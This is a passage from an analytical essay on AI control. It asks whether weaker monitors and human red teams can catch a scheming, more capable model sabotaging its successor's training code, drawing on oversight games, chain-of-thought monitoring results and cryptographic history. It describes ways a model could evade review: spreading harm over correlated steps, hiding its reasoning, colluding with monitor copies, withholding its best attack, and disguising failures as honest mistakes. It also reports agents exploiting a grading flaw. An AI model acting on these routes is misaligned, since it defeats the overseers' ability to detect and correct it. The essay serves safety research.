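The comparison with monitoring is loose, however. In cryptography the sender's advantage comes from a secret, and it holds even against a much cleverer observer. An encrypted message also only has to hide something, whereas a harmful change has to work inside the company's own systems, where a monitor can run it, inspect it and see what it does. And nobody has shown that harmful training code can be indistinguishable from harmless code to every efficient observer. But an AI would only need to get past the company's actual monitors, which may be far from the best that their computing power allows. Cryptography shows that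 the critics' claim is coherent, but experiments are needed to find out how wide a capability gap would make it true.

### Harm that takes several steps

Even a monitor with a low catch rate can protect the company if the AI has to get several harmful changes past it. As an illustration, say that a plan needs ten steps and that the monitor catches each one independently with probability 0.2. The chance that the whole plan goes unseen is

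(1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.11.

A monitor that catches each step with probability 0.2 stops a ten-step plan about nine times in ten. If the catch rate falls to 0.05, the plan goes unseen about 60% of the time, and at 0.01 it goes unseen about 90% of the time. With a catch rate of 0.01, the plan would need about 222 steps to face the same chance of being caught as it did at 0.2. The company would get that same 0.01 rate by choosing 1% of its changes at random to check, so the monitor would do no better than random checks.

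Independence is a generous assumption, because all ten steps have the same author and serve the same plan, and whatever led the monitor to miss the first may well lead it to miss the others. Say that it catches 40% of the steps in half of all plans and none in the other half. Its average catch rate is still 20%, but now a plan goes unseen about half the time:

½ × 0.6^10 + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.50.

Whatever the numbers, if a monitor is better at catching some kinds of plan than others, more plans escape than its average catch rate suggests. (This is because (1 − *p*)^10 is a convex function of *p*, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average *p*.) An AI that knew which kinds of plan the monitor tends to miss would escape detection even more often.

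Links between the steps can also help the monitor. Ten changes that each look harmless may look odd together, and if a plan fails at the seventh step, investigators have a record of the first six. After catching the model once, the company could reread everything the model has written. But to notice that ten changes are part of one plan, a monitor has to understand roughly what they are for, which a weaker monitor may be unable to do.

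### Games between models of unequal ability

This arithmetic doesn't show how quickly catch rates fall as the capability gap widens. To investigate this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which an attacker tries to get past a guard. They paired the models with one another in both roles.

The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A player has about a 9% chance of beating an opponent rated 400 points higher. The researchers gave each model one rating as an attacker and another as a guard. They compared both with a rough measure of general ability, the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the attacker's general rating were 400 points above the guard's.

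| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk among themselves to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

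The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight, even though it looks like an exception, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a guard that plays at random almost never wins.

The estimates also allow for what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. This helps if the task favours the guard. For example, if a guard beats an equally capable attacker 10 times in 11, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, the guard has an even chance against an attacker 400 points stronger. Adding one model halfway between them raises the chance of success to 58%, because each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single check succeeds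 9% of the time, but the two smaller checks both succeed only 6% of the time. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages can lower the overall chance of success.

The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points, so the researchers estimated the effect of a 400-point gap by extending the lines they had fitted to the results. They also found that in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped guards more than attackers, so guards would have won more often if both sides had improved together. The danger in those games came from the gap between the two sides, and developers who could keep their monitors close behind their strongest models would have little to fear from progress itself.

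Backdoor Code, the game most like the imagined company's review, gave the opposite result, with general ability helping attackers much more than guards. But the more capable attackers did better mainly because they more often produced a hidden fault that worked. When a fault worked, guards were no more likely to miss it if a more capable model had written it. The detection argument implies that more capable models will hide harm better, but that did not happen among these models.

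These models were weak by present standards. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, and none was close to strongly superhuman. Their faults were in single short programs and were often obvious to people. The researchers had also told the models to attack, and describing an escape in a role-playing game is much easier than carrying one out. The games are reasonable evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap widens and that the rate depends heavily on the task, but 10% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real review would catch a real attack.

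### Reading the written reasoning

The monitors in Backdoor Code saw only the finished program. Many current models also produce written reasoning, which can help a weaker monitor follow a stronger model's thinking. A club chess player who could not have found a grandmaster's plan can usually follow it once the grandmaster explains it. The same change to the training code might come from very different reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning and the change has more evidence than one that reads only the change.

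OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Google counts this method among its most effective techniques, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi's commentary on the safety report for Google's model of that name. The method works only if the reasoning contains information that reveals the misbehaviour and the monitor recognises it.

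Monitors can fail to recognise whether reasoning is correct even when it is short and complete. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a small open model whether pieces of code had security flaws, then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade its analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They gave the right grade 42% of the time, but would have scored 53% by calling every analysis correct. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, they did slightly better than the equivalent baseline, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

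In one case the small model argued that a certain character hidden in a text would make a program overrun its memory. All three jurors accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops reading at that character. The jury identified only four of the 34 incorrect analyses from this model and two larger ones. When Li and colleagues made the jurors quote evidence from the code for each part of a claimed flaw, the jurors judged almost no analyses correct. They now rejected correct analyses instead of accepting incorrect ones, and were no better at telling the two apart.

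Lack of general ability does not explain this, since the jury included models much stronger than the one it was grading. Two human experts given the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the materials did contain useful information. The test had only 59 cases for the small model and concerned honest mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a monitor that can read reasoning can also use it.

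John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a critic of AI control, doubts that monitors will be able to use models' written reasoning at all if it becomes much longer. Today's written reasoning is a fairly short train of thought. Wentworth argues that if developers reach transformative AI by making it several orders of magnitude longer, it will be more like the record of a whole simulated society. Nobody could read a significant fraction of it, and samples would not help much because a passage's meaning would depend on so much else in the record. Producing an accurate summary would be a hard research problem.

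Wentworth adds that someone in such a society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole were harmless. A monitor that looked for such talk would raise constant false alarms. It could also miss real harm, because what a large organisation does often has little to do with what its members say. For example, a charity can talk endlessly about reducing poverty while having quite different effects.

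Length is the weaker part of this objection, since AI monitors can read far more than people can. The drift between words and effects is harder to answer, because adding readers does not fix it. It might matter less if developers could trace which parts of the record led to a particular change and have monitors concentrate on those, but it is unknown whether they could do this for a record of that size. The objection also depends on how models develop, and would not apply to a system that produced competent safety research from reasoning of ordinary length.

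### Reasoning that leaves things out

The written reasoning may also stop mentioning what a monitor needs to know, as happened in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent (Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026).

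The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, so a monitor that relied on those mentions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at first and at most 64% later. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was gradually giving up shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

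The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. The result is still troubling because the effect did not require a scheming model. Training favoured attempts whose reasoning did not mention the shortcut, so the model gradually produced more of them. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

Leaving a model's written reasoning out of training may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT stands for chain of thought), found that penalising a model's final outputs can also change what its reasoning mentions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists other reasons to expect the reasoning to become less useful. Developers may reward models for keeping it short, larger models may need less of it, and new kinds of model may not write any.

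Other accidents seem to have done less damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some of its models during training, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well monitors could read it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had similar accidents. When three Claude models, including Mythos, were trained, the grading process could see their reasoning in 8% of episodes. The amount of training pressure on the reasoning probably matters. In earlier experiments, light penalties on reasoning improved models' behaviour, while heavy ones taught models to hide their intentions and misbehave anyway. Other researchers have restored informative reasoning in models that had lost it, so the damage may be reversible.

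Monitors have a further advantage when a task is difficult, because the model may have to plan it in writing. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often keep its written reasoning from revealing what it is doing when it has a motive to, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. If sabotaging its successor is hard enough for the model, its reasoning may therefore expose the sabotage even though the finished change would not. More capable models can do more without writing it down, however, and may not need to write out a plan that took an earlier model pages. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore delay the point at which a weaker monitor fails, but this helps less as the capability gap grows.

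### Monitors as strong as the model they watch

The company could close the capability gap by using a monitor as capable as the untrusted model, such as a second copy of it or a rival company's model. But a model that capable is untrusted itself. A copy has had the same training, so if the original is scheming, the copy probably is too. It might recognise the harmful change and let it through. Researchers call it *collusion* when AIs that are supposed to check each other cooperate against the people relying on the check.

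Even if both models are scheming, the monitor will collude only if it wants the particular attack to succeed, recognises it, and expects to get away with letting it through. Copies of one model are well placed to recognise each other's plans, since each can work out what it would have done in the other's position. But they may not have the same goals. Two copies that want the same change in the world have a reason to cooperate, while a copy that cares mainly about its own survival or rewards may gain more by reporting the other. Models from different companies are less likely to share goals, but they have learned from much of the same text. If that has given them the same blind spots, they will miss the same attacks even without colluding.

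Developers have the most influence over whether a monitor can expect to get away with approving harmful outputs. They can plant harmful outputs of their own among the real ones and catch a monitor that approves them. This works only while the monitor cannot tell the planted outputs from the real ones, and a more capable monitor is more likely to spot the difference.

There is little evidence yet on how copies of a capable model treat one another's misconduct. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked together on mathematical problems until one found a flaw in the grading. After that, 14 agents exploited the flaw, 62 never noticed, and 24 refused, some of whom reported the others. Copies of one model evidently don't always act together. But the cheating served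 no long-term plan, and copies scheming towards a settled common aim might be far more consistent. Nobody had assigned the agents to watch one another either, so the 62 that never noticed are weak evidence of what an appointed monitor would miss.

Debate rewards two equally capable models for exposing each other's errors to a weaker judge. Engels and colleagues found that more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, which is encouraging. But they assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and they acknowledge that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

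The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, says that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, including in safety evaluations. It warns that people may therefore struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

People need to trust a monitor as capable as the AI it watches only when it flags nothing. If it flags a change, it can point to the harmful lines and explain the damage, and people can check the explanation themselves. The company can therefore gain from adding a strong untrusted monitor to its weak trusted one, provided that it doesn't take the lack of a flag from the strong monitor as evidence that a change is safe. If the company reserves 150 of its 300 daily readings for each monitor, a strong monitor that colludes with the AI can waste half of the reviewers' time,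 but the trusted monitor can still use the other half.

Replacing the trusted monitor with an untrusted one would be much riskier, because a colluding monitor could then keep people from seeing the harmful change. Even honest alarms lose their value when people can no longer follow the explanation. If no engineer can understand either the monitor's argument that a change is harmful or the author model's argument that it is safe, the company has only the conflicting claims of two untrusted models.

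## Attacks that human testers cannot anticipate

The company's red team spends three months attacking its review, and by the end the review catches everything the testers submit. The company then reasons as follows:

1. The testers have found no attack that gets past the review.
2. The testers are at least as good at finding attacks as the untrusted model, so they would have found one if it could.
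3. So the untrusted model has no attack that gets past the review.

Three months of testing can establish the first premise, that the review stops the testers' attacks, but not the second, that the model is no better at devising attacks than the testers are. Without the second premise, the test shows only that the review can stop people like the testers. Critics of monitoring argue that this premise is false for a strongly superhuman model, which may devise attacks that no team of experts could.

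How much the company learns from a clean test depends on how likely the testers were to find an attack if the model had one. Call this chance *r*, and suppose that before the test the company thinks it as likely as not that the model has an attack. If the testers find nothing, the chance that it has one becomes

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 90%, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. With the same report from the testers, it falls only to 47% if *r* is 10%, and stays at 50% if *r* is zero.

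### Why testers miss an attack

Sometimes testers know of an attack but cannot carry it out. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer would break RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, but nobody has built one that large. Testers can account for an attack like this by assuming it succeeds. For example, they might assume the model can write a harmful change that no monitor would flag, and then check whether anything else would limit the damage.

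Testers could find other kinds of attack if they had more time. SIKE was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose encryption that quantum computers could not break. Belgian researchers cracked it in just over an hour using a decades-old mathematical theory, according to SC Magazine's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks, researchers*. SIKE's designers had access to the theory all along. NIST officials have noted that every round of the competition revealed an unforeseen weakness in a candidate, so longer testing finds attacks of this sort.

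An attack may also rest on a fact that no human knows yet, perhaps about mathematics, computer hardware or how training shapes a model. To find the attack, testers would first have to discover that fact without knowing which field to look in, so extra months help much less here. A model slightly more capable than the testers will mostly find attacks they could have found with more time, but a strongly superhuman model may also find attacks that depend on its own discoveries.

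### Ciphers that somebody else could break

Cryptographers have relied on the same inference for decades. They can rarely prove outright that a cipher is secure, so they publish it, invite experts to attack it, and trust it more the longer it survives. At a 2024 conference, the cryptographer Tal Rabin described such security assumptions as in some ways a social belief system, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

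Testers have wrongly judged systems safe when someone outside their group knew more than they did. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its designers had discovered a powerful general method for breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, they kept it secret. Academic cryptographers published the method only in 1990. In the meantime, designers elsewhere tested their ciphers against every attack they knew and judged them safe. One of these ciphers, FEAL, released in Japan in 1987, turned out to be easy to break with the secret method. IBM's cipher held up well because its designers had prepared for the attack.

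FEAL's designers could not have learned from their own tests that IBM and the NSA knew an attack that the designers did not. The people at IBM and the NSA were about as able as everyone else in the field and were ahead by only one idea. A strongly superhuman model could have many ideas that its human testers lack.

HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was another candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found a weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The weakness cut the expected number of steps needed to attack the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to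 attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and the public in July. The designers then withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to the security company Keyfactor.

Experts might well have found this weakness with more time. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain property would make an attack possible, but had left open whether HAWK had that property. It is also unclear how many hours experts spent on HAWK in those two years. The case shows that a respectable human review missed something an AI could find, but it does not show that no human team could have found it.

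### The lattice result

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a discovery that had surprised specialists more. It concerned lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers build encryption on problems about lattices that they believe even quantum computers cannot solve. They often use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties, to make the encryption faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks make essentially no use of these properties, so they break structured lattices no more easily than any others.

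An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. If a lattice has a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the algorithm takes about

*n*^O(log *n*)

steps, where the O hides a constant that may be large. Cryptographers had expected the cost to grow exponentially. The difference is considerable. Doubling *n* squares a cost of 2^*n*, but it multiplies a cost of *n*^(log₂ *n*) by only 2*n*².

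This does not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several members had received the results two weeks earlier. The panel found that against these standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The algorithm's advantage appears as *n* grows, whereas the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

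The result therefore contradicted one of the experts' theoretical expectations, but their practical judgment still held. One independent reviewer said that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise", according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its three other papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. For the red-team argument, the result is good evidence that an AI can discover facts that specialists did not expect, but weaker evidence that such facts lead to working attacks.

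Other discoveries that week may be closer to working attacks. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new, valid discovery unrelated to the lattice paper, but would not identify the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). OpenAI and Anthropic then said that their unreleased models had found the flaws, that the flaws "have always existed", and that the companies would not publish the methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

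If so, the flaws were there the whole time experts were testing these algorithms and coming to trust them. People who use the algorithms today are in much the same position as FEAL's designers, except that somebody has told them an attack exists, which a scheming model would not do.

Ciphers get more thorough testing than an AI company's review is likely to get. Experts around the world attack them for years, and everyone agrees on what counts as a break. If AI can surprise those experts, a red team with three months should expect surprises too. But cryptography is close to mathematics, where AI is especially strong, and anyone can study a published cipher in private for as long as they like. To get past a review, the model also has to predict how particular people and monitors will react, which may be harder to work out in private.

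### Abilities that nobody predicted

Testers decide which attacks to try partly by judging what the model can do. That judgment can go out of date suddenly, according to an account that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November 2026. Pachocki tracks progress by *log-perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the text has *N* tokens, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

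*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. e^−*L* is the typical probability that the model gave to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code. The table below adds these typical probabilities to the scores and abilities that OpenAI gives.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What models could do |
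|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Converse fluently |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make good use of written reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematical results. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. Zvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, went further and said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and says that "we may not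 be testing for them today".

Log-perplexity is an imperfect measure of ability. Zvi points out that it covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later phases. Falling log-perplexity may not have caused the leap in mathematics either, since many things about the models were improving at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. These are good reasons not to forecast abilities from log-perplexity. But if the best single measure misses much of what makes a model capable, testers get even less warning of new abilities.

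A better reply is that OpenAI noticed the mathematical leap because it had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Testers can catch an ability that nobody predicted if they are already testing for it, which works for abilities that people want and have thought of, such as proving theorems. They are less likely to catch an ability that nobody has thought to test, or one that a scheming model has reason to hide. An unusual talent for getting past reviewers could fit both descriptions.

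### Time, attempts and knowledge of the defences

Testers have large advantages over the model they stand in for. They can attack the real review thousands of times, see why each attempt failed and try again. The model may get only one attempt. So the testers can be a good deal less skilled than the model and still find its attack first. Suppose that each attempt by the testers has one chance in a thousand of hitting on a working attack. Over 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that they find one is

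1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an attack, the same 3,000 attempts have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. The attempts also aren't really independent, because the same people make them with the same knowledge. Testers can therefore use time and repetition to compensate if the model finds in a day what experts would find in months, but not if experts would not find the attack at all.

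A model that gets only one attempt is at a disadvantage as long as it cannot tell beforehand whether an attack will work. Someone who breaks a published cipher can usually test the method in private before using it. A model that could predict its monitors' reactions almost as well as the testers can observe them could similarly check an attack in advance, so it would lose little by having no practice. It would also get more than one attempt if its failures looked like honest mistakes.

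The testers' knowledge of the defences helps most when the model has little information about them. Testers can read the monitor's instructions and find out which changes people look at closely, while the model has to infer this from what it sees. But a model that writes most of a company's code may have written parts of the review system too. Testers can also know every detail of a design without knowing everything that follows from it, so their knowledge stops helping once the model can work out consequences that they cannot. HAWK's designers, for example, knew HAWK completely, but the weakness that Claude found was a mathematical consequence of their own choices.

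Defenders can also leave a margin for attacks they have not foreseen. The standard 128-bit version of AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles a message in ten rounds. Researchers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how close they are to breaking the full cipher. In 2026 Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher was still safe. An AI company could similarly require its review to catch testers given advantages that the model lacks, or to work even if one of its monitors misses everything.

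Such a margin can cover attacks that nobody has described in detail. Whitehouse said the undisclosed discovery, even if unexpected, was broadly among the scenarios Britain's agency had been considering, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. But while cryptographers can count rounds and computing steps, nobody has a comparable unit for how much more ingenious an attack must be to get past a review. A margin also protects more reliably against better versions of known attacks than against a new idea that defeats several layers at once.

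Cryptographers do not count on anticipating every attack. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes cryptography as a field that actively prepares for its algorithms to fail. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly. A company can similarly combine monitors that work in different ways. Quick replacement is harder to copy, because people must learn that a safeguard is broken while they still have time to act. A better review, for example, will not undo a harmful change that has already shaped a successor model's goals.

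### Testing with the help of AI

The most promising way to make up for the capability gap is to give the testers their own AI systems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that we should encourage people with the best AI models to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would increase our trust in it more. CIRG used AI models to improve the lattice attack and estimate its cost. If the testers' AI is as good at finding attacks as the untrusted model, the second premise of the company's inference may still hold.

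A trusted model can help in this way only while it is nearly as capable as the untrusted one. Anthropic writes that in one year language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that had escaped years of expert review. A trusted model one year older than Mythos Preview would probably have been of little use against HAWK. If abilities arrive as abruptly as Pachocki describes, even a model one generation behind can be too weak in the field the attack draws on.

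People also have to check what their AI helpers find. Claude developed its improved attack on seven-round AES in a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it. Testers can likewise submit an AI's proposed attack to a copy of the review to see whether it gets through, but they may still struggle to judge whether a change they can't understand would do harm.

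That leaves the untrusted model itself, which is the tester best matched to its own abilities. As with an untrusted monitor, people can check whatever it reports, but not what it leaves out. A scheming model could report a dozen good attacks and withhold the one it meant to use. In the earlier formula, *r* would then be the chance that the model reveals its best attack, which could be zero however capable it is. Treating the model's silence as evidence that the review is safe would be circular, because it assumes that the model is not scheming, and the review exists because the company cannot assume that.

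Even an honest model can mislead a company by reporting that it found no attack. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the known attacks on AES, it gave up, explaining that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. It found the improved attack only after a researcher repeatedly pressed it to look for new ideas. A company that gets such an answer cannot easily tell whether the model searched thoroughly, barely tried, or is hiding something.

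Developers can test for some of this by planting flaws in the review and seeing whether the model reports them. But they can plant only flaws that they know about, and a scheming model can report any flaw it expects them to know about while hiding others. Developers can also ask untrusted models from several companies, since only one of them needs to reveal an attack. If none of them reports one, that is somewhat better evidence that there is no attack, provided that at least one model could have found it and would have reported it.

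## Whether monitoring a superintelligence is impossible in principle

A company can look for better tools to deal with illegible code, weak monitors or unimaginative testers. Some authors argue that no tools would be good enough to monitor a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. One of their arguments rests on a mathematical proof, and the others rest on judgments about what a much more capable mind could do.

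### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a program, called Halt. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When Contrary runs on its own text, it stops if Halt outputs that it won't and runs forever if Halt outputs that it will, so Halt is wrong in either case.

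Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, applied this result to harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always finishes and correctly decides, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
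3. If *T* stops, the new program goes on to the harmful step. If *T* runs forever, it never gets there. So the new program does harm exactly when *T* stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that the AI could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They define containing the AI as preventing it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise, and they conclude that nobody can write a procedure that does this.

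The theorem rules out only an overseer who always reaches a verdict, never approves a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. The last condition is essential, because an overseer who blocks every program never lets a harmful one through. An overseer who is allowed to block harmless programs can approve those they can certify as harmless and refuse the rest.

Time limits also avoid the problem. Nobody has a general way to tell whether *T* ever stops, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a billion steps by running it for that long. A company could run the program from step 2 in isolation up to such a limit and see whether it reaches the harmful step. The company would then have to recognise that step as harmful. The proof assumes that this is possible, but if the practical arguments about illegible outputs and weak monitors are right, overseers cannot do it.

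The proof doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence either, so it applies equally to the programs on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, though people reasonably use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but grant that computability theory cannot answer that question.

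They also considered limiting the AI to programs and inputs that people can prove safe. They rejected this because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and would respond to the whole state of the world, which it would need to do to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. A general-purpose language doesn't prevent proofs about a particular program, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show. The breadth of the task is a much more serious obstacle, but it depends on what people want from the AI, and they could choose to give it narrower tasks.

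One of the paper's own examples shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A *busy beaver* is a program for a very simple theoretical computer that writes more symbols before stopping than any other program of its size. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved, but by 2024 an online collaboration had settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. Difficulty can grow very quickly with size, however. The five-state champion runs for 47,176,870 steps, while the six-state record in 2016 was already over 10^36,534 steps.

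Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that containment also depends on how a program works. For example, two programs can give the same answers while one briefly writes a secret into memory that an observer can read. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a property, so Fox thinks it remains open whether a procedure could decide it. The objection does not help an overseer much, because Fox's definition gives them more to check.

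Other authors conclude that control is impossible because they require it to be complete. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Employers do not have such control over their staff. Haider then recommends monitoring AI systems as they run, with human oversight, and accepting a small chance of error. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI. *Why humans won’t control superhuman AIs*, a forum post, omits "fully" and argues from the halting problem and Rice's theorem that human control is extremely unlikely, which does not follow from either.

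Haider also uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. An AI that acts only on what it can prove therefore has difficulty proving that a more powerful successor's reasoning will always be sound. But an overseer doesn't need this guarantee if they can check the successor's proofs one at a time.

### An AI that can only answer yes or no

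Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate battery materials and knows that exactly one works. Testing each takes a day. The laboratory allows a superintelligence to answer only yes or no, and first asks whether the working material is among the first 500. Each answer halves the list, so ten answers are enough to leave one material, since 2^10 is 1,024. The laboratory then tests that material. If the AI lied, the test fails and the laboratory has lost a day.

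This arrangement is safe if all 1,000 materials are safe to test, because the answers can only affect which of them the laboratory tests. The laboratory doesn't need to predict the AI's answers or understand the reasons for them. But it must ensure that the AI can send no signals other than yes and no, for instance by releasing each answer at a fixed time so that the AI can't send a message by delaying.

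This safety makes the AI less useful to the laboratory. The laboratory had to supply the list, so the AI could not suggest a material that nobody had thought of. The laboratory learned which material works but not why. It also had to ask a question whose answer it could check afterwards at a tolerable cost. The imagined company could not safely ask whether a change to its training code is harmless, because if the AI falsely answered "yes", the company would have no reliable way to find out before the change had shaped the successor.

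Allowing more answers makes the AI more useful but also brings back the danger. With *k* yes-or-no answers, the AI can send any of 2^*k* messages. At eight bits per character, 8,000 answers can spell out 1,000 characters of code. The company would then face the usual difficulty of judging whether a code change is safe, and it could not have prepared for each of the 2^8000 possible messages.

An AI with no contact with the world is even safer, but Fox, following the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that it could not help with any real problem. Overseers can therefore choose almost any level of safety for a superintelligence if they accept that it will be less useful.

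### Strategies that nobody can foresee

A simple overseer could control a brilliant agent in a world where the agent could only play noughts and crosses. An argument that control is impossible therefore has to depend on something about the actual world or about what people want the agent to do there.

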